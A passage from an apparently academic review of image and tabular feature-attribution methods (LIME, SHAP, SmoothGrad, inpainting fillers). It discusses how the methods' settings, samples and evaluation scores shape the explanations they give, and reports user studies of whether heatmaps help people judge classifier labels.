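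Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to realistic removal on principle. Their simplest example is a function of two features that ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the task is to divide the difference of ½ between the features. The division uses Shapley values, which average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be revealed.

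Suppose a perfect inpainter fills in a hidden feature with a value that is likely given the visible one. Revealing x₂ = 1 then implies that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. Each feature receives an attribution of ¼, although the function never uses x₂. If the hidden feature is instead drawn independently of the visible one, x₁ receives ½ and x₂ receives 0. A method that hides one feature at a time, like SP-G, would wrongly give x₁, the only feature the function uses, a score of zero, because the inpainter would recover x₁ from x₂ and the output would stay at 1.

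Janzing and colleagues conclude that hidden features should be drawn independently of the visible ones. They want to learn what happens when someone sets an input to a value, and this intervention breaks the usual links between inputs. In a photograph, this would mean filling the hole with pieces of unrelated pictures, which produces the kind of incoherent image that Agarwal and Nguyen wanted to avoid. When features are correlated, no filler can be both independent of the visible features and consistent with them. Agarwal and Nguyen also describe removal as an intervention, but they mean taking the object out of the scene. Inpainting suits someone who wants to know how the classifier would label the scene if the freight car weren't there, but it is a poor guide to which pixels the network uses in its calculation.

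### Newer inpainters and their settings

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), Qiu, Yang and colleagues doubted that inpainting solves the out-of-distribution problem. An inpainted picture can look plausible and still be out-of-distribution, and inpainting replaces the feature with content that depends on the inpainter rather than removing it. They kept the grey patches and multiplied each sample's probability by an "inlier score", which runs from 0 for a picture that looks to the network like a fully greyed-out one to 1 for a picture as typical as the original. This lowers high probabilities for unusual pictures, but it can't raise a probability that is already near zero, which was the problem with LIME's jigsaw-like samples.

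Later measurements support the first of these doubts. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compared altered pictures with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how differently a network responds to two sets of images. LIME's samples scored 30.5 and DeepFill's scored 56.5, so DeepFill's were less natural by this measure. But this version of LIME fills each superpixel with its own average colour, which is gentler than the uniform grey used in 2020, so the result doesn't show that DeepFill was worse than grey. A newer inpainter, LaMa, scored 6.7.

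LaMa fills gaps so well that it created a new problem, because it can reconstruct an object from slivers left outside the mask. These slivers remain because superpixels rarely follow the edge of an object exactly. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask covered nearly all of the fruit, but LaMa used the traces at the edge to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by extending the mask a few pixels beyond each superpixel, after which LaMa filled the gap with background.

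The width of that margin is a new setting. They tried widths of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels on 100 pictures. To evaluate the results, they cropped each picture to its highest-scoring area and gave better marks to small crops that the classifier still recognised. Their method, LILI, beat LIME at every width, but its lead was almost three times as large at 3 pixels as at 8.

Lindl and colleagues also tested stability, and got the opposite of the 2020 result. Over ten runs on each picture, agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. They suggest that LIME is more stable because it always makes a hidden superpixel look the same, whereas an inpainter's fill changes with what else is hidden. The wider masks also overlap their neighbours. The two studies used different classifiers, fill colours and similarity measures,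 so the new result doesn't refute the old one, but inpainting clearly doesn't make LIME more stable in general.

With the most powerful inpainters, results again depend on the random seed. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove harbour seals from drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. In 36 of 44 pictures, the seal detector then found nothing, which suggests that it relies on the seals rather than the ice. But when they replaced seals with boats, one boat went undetected while a similar-looking one was detected as a seal with a confidence of 0.45. They report that results depend on the seed, the mask's outline and padding, and two of the generator's own settings. They fixed the seed at 42, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show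 what another seed would have given.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use inpainting to score existing maps instead of making new ones. They mask the 10% to 50% of an image that a map ranks highest, have Stable Diffusion fill the gap to match the classifier's second-choice label, and check whether the classifier switches to that label. On the convolutional networks they tested, SmoothGrad came first when the test deleted, blurred or averaged out pixels, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad came first with inpainting.

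Cohen and colleagues think SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered maps, because removing scattered pixels makes a picture look strange, and that alone can change the label. Their own test may be biased against such maps. Stable Diffusion works poorly with isolated pixels, so they first average each map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which blurs away fine detail. The test also works only for labels the generator can draw, which for ResNet-50 is 661 of the 1,000.

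In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found that no single fill colour worked best across networks and datasets. Their method, ConvAD, avoids the need to choose a filler. It leaves the photograph unchanged and, layer by layer, sets to zero the values inside the network that come from the hidden region. To test an explanation, they pasted its pixels onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network gave the same label. ConvAD's explanations did 30% to 40% better on average than those of other methods.

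The method requires access to the network's internals, and so far it works only for convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping windows. Some windows contain both hidden and visible pixels, and a threshold determines how much of a window must be visible for its value to count. Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero in every experiment, so they haven't shown how much other values would change the explanations.

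## Whether sensitivity to settings shows that an explanation is wrong

Bansal and colleagues argued that high sensitivity to arbitrary settings casts doubt on whether an explanation is correct. But two maps of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different quantities. There are two main replies to the critique. One is that much of the variation is sampling error, which shrinks with more computation. The other is that settings such as patch size determine what the map measures, so changing them should change the map.

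### Error that shrinks with more samples

SmoothGrad scores each pixel by averaging its gradient over N noisy copies of a picture. If the gradient varies between copies with a standard deviation of s, the score typically differs by s/√N from the limit it would reach with endless copies. Going from 50 copies to 800 multiplies N by 16, which cuts this error to a quarter.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a similar result for the whole map. Suppose that no gradient of the classifier is longer than G. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the map lies within a distance ε of its limit once

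N ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where d is the number of inputs and C is a constant. In their experiments, on synthetic data and data from online shopping and finance, far fewer copies were enough. The first author is Sushant Agarwal, but the group also includes Chirag Agarwal, who worked on both the SAM study and the inpainting paper.

This affects how to read SAM's SmoothGrad test, which compared 50-copy maps with maps from 100 to 800 copies. If two maps use independent noise, the average squared difference between their 50-copy and 800-copy scores is s²/50 + s²/800, and 94% of that comes from the 50-copy map. The test therefore mainly measured the error of the default 50-copy setting. Between two 800-copy maps, the average squared difference would be 12% as large.

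LIME's random error also shrinks with more samples, but its linear fit needs a good number to work at all. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tried over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. To score a map, they hid the pixels in steps, first from lowest-ranked to highest and then in reverse, and took the difference between the average class probabilities for the two orders. With random sampling, LIME scored 6.8% at 50 samples, 24.1% at 400, and 25.8% at either 4,000 or 8,000, the larger number used depending on the network.

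The first score is probably so low because they divided each picture into about 49 segments. LIME then has to fit 49 weights and a constant, and 50 samples are just enough to determine those 50 numbers, so it fits the noise as well. A simpler formula, which averages the predictions for each segment, scored 16.0% with the same number of samples.

LIME's default of 1,000 samples is past the steep part of this curve, but the scores are averages, and single maps can still change with the seed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe two earlier remedies: taking more samples (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and averaging many runs (Visani and colleagues, 2022). With either, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 runs of the classifier per picture instead of 1,000.

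More samples also can't correct a poor choice of filler. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the classifier labels many of LIME's grey samples as jigsaw puzzles or mazes. With enough of these samples, every seed would give the same map, but that map would still describe how the classifier responds to pictures full of grey shapes.

### Random variation in SHAP

Hwang and colleagues studied SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. They used tables of personal data, so their results concern rankings of features such as savings or employment history, rather than heatmaps. SHAP replaces a missing feature with values from a background sample, here 50 or 100 rows of the training data. To isolate SHAP's own randomness, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the explainer's seed, which mainly changed the background sample. In one example, the model confidently rated a loan applicant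 as high-risk, and two explanations of that rating shared none of their top three features.

On the two smaller datasets, with 988 and 392 people, retraining the model changed the explanations more than SHAP's own randomness did. SHAP's randomness dominated only on the largest, with income data on 45,960 people. Some of the changes in ranking matter little. In the credit data, one feature clearly came first and the next few were nearly tied, so tiny changes in their scores reordered them. In the income data, however, the leading features changed places.

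Hwang and colleagues also report that disagreement over the top three features often came close to a randomized baseline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their baseline consists of partly shuffled copies of one shared ranking, and they chose the amount of shuffling to match the variability they had observed.

Changing the background sample can add random error or change the question, depending on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to compare an applicant with everyone in the training data, 100 random rows are only a small sample, and a larger one should bring the runs closer together. A user who compares the applicant only with people who received a loan is asking a different question and should get a different answer, however many rows they use.

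### Settings that change what the map measures

The same distinction applies to SmoothGrad, whose noise level σ determines the map it converges to as samples increase. Agarwal and colleagues show that a pixel's score tends towards the covariance between its noisy value and the classifier's output, divided by σ². They also show that C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of greying them out, has the same limit. With unlimited samples, the two methods therefore give the same map if they use the same noise, despite their different procedures, but SmoothGrad gives different maps at different noise levels.

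A function of two inputs is enough to show this:

L(x₁, x₂) = x₁³ + x₂/10

At the point (0, 0), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 0.1. SmoothGrad averages them over the noise, which gives x₁ a score of 3σ² and leaves x₂ at 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the scores are 0.03 and 0.1, so x₂ ranks first. With σ = 0.3, they are 0.27 and 0.1, so x₁ ranks first. Neither ranking has any sampling error. They differ because x₂ has more influence very close to the point, while x₁ has more over a wider area.

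Patch size works in a similar way. Sliding a 5-pixel patch over the large tennis ball tests whether the classifier depends on any one small piece of it, while a much larger patch tests whether the classifier depends on the ball at all. For Integrated Gradients, the equivalent choice is the baseline, the image where its path begins. Sturmfels and colleagues examined this choice in 2020, and *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites them for the finding that the maps change with the baseline. One reason is that the method multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every perfectly black pixel gets a score of zero, even if it is part of a black sheep.

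In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. They draw partly on Han and colleagues (2022), who treated explanations as simple functions that approximate the classifier around one input. Approximations over different neighbourhoods can differ and all be accurate. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise checking that two maps explain the same output, use the same features and make the same assumptions about missing features, and then measuring the sampling error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts against a method.

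The critics reply that users rarely know which question they have asked. Hwang and colleagues point out that people are seldom told about the randomness in explanation tools, and that they treat an explanation as a property of the decision itself. A doctor looking at a heatmap of a scan wants to know what the classifier relied on, not what happens when someone covers a square 29 pixels wide. The researchers who chose these settings by eye usually had no particular question in mind either.

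The settings can matter more than the method. Pihlgren and Främling found that how they divided and smoothed the picture affected their quality score more than the formula that turned predictions into attributions. When they hid one segment at a time, all five formulas had the same average score, 13.3%. Comparing two methods with their default settings may therefore mostly compare the settings.

### Three kinds of setting

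SAM's settings fall into three groups, which need different remedies.

| Kind | Settings in the SAM study | Effect of more computation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | LIME's seed and sample count; SmoothGrad's sample count | The maps converge | Take more samples and report the remaining spread |
| Optimisation | MP's seed and number of iterations | The maps may converge, if the search settles | Run several searches and compare their final values |
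| Question-defining | Patch size; SmoothGrad's noise level; MP's blur radius; LIME's number of superpixels | The differences remain | State the choice and the reason for it |

The critique is right about maps made with too few samples, and users can measure the error by changing the seed. When two maps differ because of settings that define the question, the disagreement doesn't show that either map is wrong.

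MP is harder to classify because its search can stop in different places, and because a picture may have several equally small regions whose blurring destroys the class score. If blurring either a dog's head or its body is enough, one seed may find the head and another the body, and both masks are correct. But MP has an advantage over LIME here because it minimises a known quantity. A user can compare that quantity for two masks made at the same settings, and if it is clearly higher for one, the search that produced that mask failed.

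### Stable maps that are wrong

Agreement between maps isn't evidence that they are right. The 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't depend on that learning. Bansal and colleagues liken the methods that failed this test to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture whatever the classifier does. Such a map could be stable across seeds and settings. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

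Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, FASS, measures how stable a map is when the settings stay the same but the picture is rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or given added noise. The map ought to change if the predicted class does, so FASS counts only pairs of pictures with the same top class. The SAM study's tests of settings always meet this condition because they keep the picture and the classifier fixed.

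On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the highest FASS score, 0.722 out of 1, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.457, a SHAP variant at 0.429 and LIME at 0.332. FASS averages SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest values. LIME's rank correlation score of 0.582 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.16, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale the correlation so that unrelated rankings get 0.5. They still describe LIME's ranking of features as comparatively well preserved.

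Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from its coarseness. It enlarges a 7 × 7 grid of values to the size of the picture, and small changes disappear in a grid that coarse. The benchmark also compares the maps from before and after a rotation or shift pixel by pixel. A faithful map would lose points because it should move with the object, while a useless map that always highlighted the centre would get a perfect score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves warn that a method can be stable and consistently wrong.

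### The scores have settings too

Scoring two maps may not settle which is better, because the scores also depend on settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested a score similar to deletion, where lower is better. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared gradient maps with KernelSHAP and with LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer. When they replaced the removed pixels with random noise, gradient maps scored best (20.23) and LRP worst (25.19). When they used blur instead, LRP scored best (19.31) and gradient maps scored 22.96. Researchers commonly use both fillers, so someone who wanted to promote LRP could choose blur without raising suspicion.

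They then searched for settings that would favour each method in turn, varying the filler, the number of pixels removed per step and whether they normalised the maps. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On 100 ImageNet pictures, gradient maps won at the standard settings and after all three searches, even when the search was meant to favour another method. But gradient maps had the worst average rank over all the combinations of settings, so they must have lost at many of the other combinations.

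Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods at every reasonable combination of settings, then averaging each method's ranks. This takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

Retraining the classifier doesn't remove the problem. In the usual test, which Pham and colleagues ran on text, researchers delete the highest-scoring features, retrain the classifier, and treat a large loss of accuracy as the sign of a good map. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this test can penalise good maps. Pixels with negative scores stay in the picture, and they often belong to the object. In a picture of a kite, part of the bird remained after the test had removed 90% of the pixels. The retrained network can learn from these pixels and keep its accuracy, which makes the map look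 bad. They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead and testing how well the network does with those.

Cai and colleagues also warn against testing a map with a different filler from the one its method used, because the attributions only make sense relative to that filler. But the text study by Pham and colleagues showed that a matching filler favours the method being tested. A benchmark with a single filler therefore favours the methods that use that filler, and matching the filler to each method means that the methods are no longer all tested in the same way.

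### Whether maps help people

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether maps help people do a task. Anh Nguyen and two coauthors did this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). They recruited 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts. Each participant saw a picture with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct.

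Some participants got no further help. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (a later method related to MP), or the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. In each of two tasks, a third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial pictures, also with wrong labels. The table gives the lay users' average accuracy in per cent.

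| Help in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Conspicuous-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the nearest training pictures helped people most, significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest training pictures than with no explanation, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right more often than any group's average on the dogs.

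Maps did better on unaltered ImageNet pictures, when results were weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur. The classifier alone, with a confidence threshold, was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with maps did 6 to 8 points better than the classifier alone. But that range includes people shown maps that did not depend on the classifier, so the maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by explaining the decision. On unaltered dog pictures, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone (81.14%), while people shown the nearest training pictures reached 82.88%.

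The experts' results were similar. Five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and six who used nearest training pictures averaged 76.67%. These groups are very small, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited people already familiar with the method they would use, so differences between the two groups of experts may explain some of the gap.

They also checked whether three localization scores predicted how well people did with a map. The highest correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and several were close to zero. Some pictures had only two viewers per kind of explanation, which makes the data noisy and would lower the correlation even if the scores were useful. They didn't test deletion or insertion scores.

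The study gives users good reason to doubt that maps help, but it doesn't show that sensitivity to settings is the cause, because Nguyen and colleagues used one fixed configuration of each method. They also dropped plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful.

### A checklist for reporting settings

If different settings amount to different questions, researchers can at least state which question they asked. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, which they say is not an agreed standard. It covers the model and the output to explain, the features, the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the sampling design. It also includes sample counts, random seeds, variance estimates where feasible, and the result of a randomisation test like that of Adebayo and colleagues.

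With this information, a reader could tell whether two LIME maps differ because of the seed or because one researcher used 50 superpixels and the other 150. The checklist is for authors and reviewers, though, and does little for a patient or loan applicant who sees only the finished explanation. It also requires at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, but not results at several settings of those scores, so a researcher could complete all ten items and still report only results with the filler that makes a favoured method score best.
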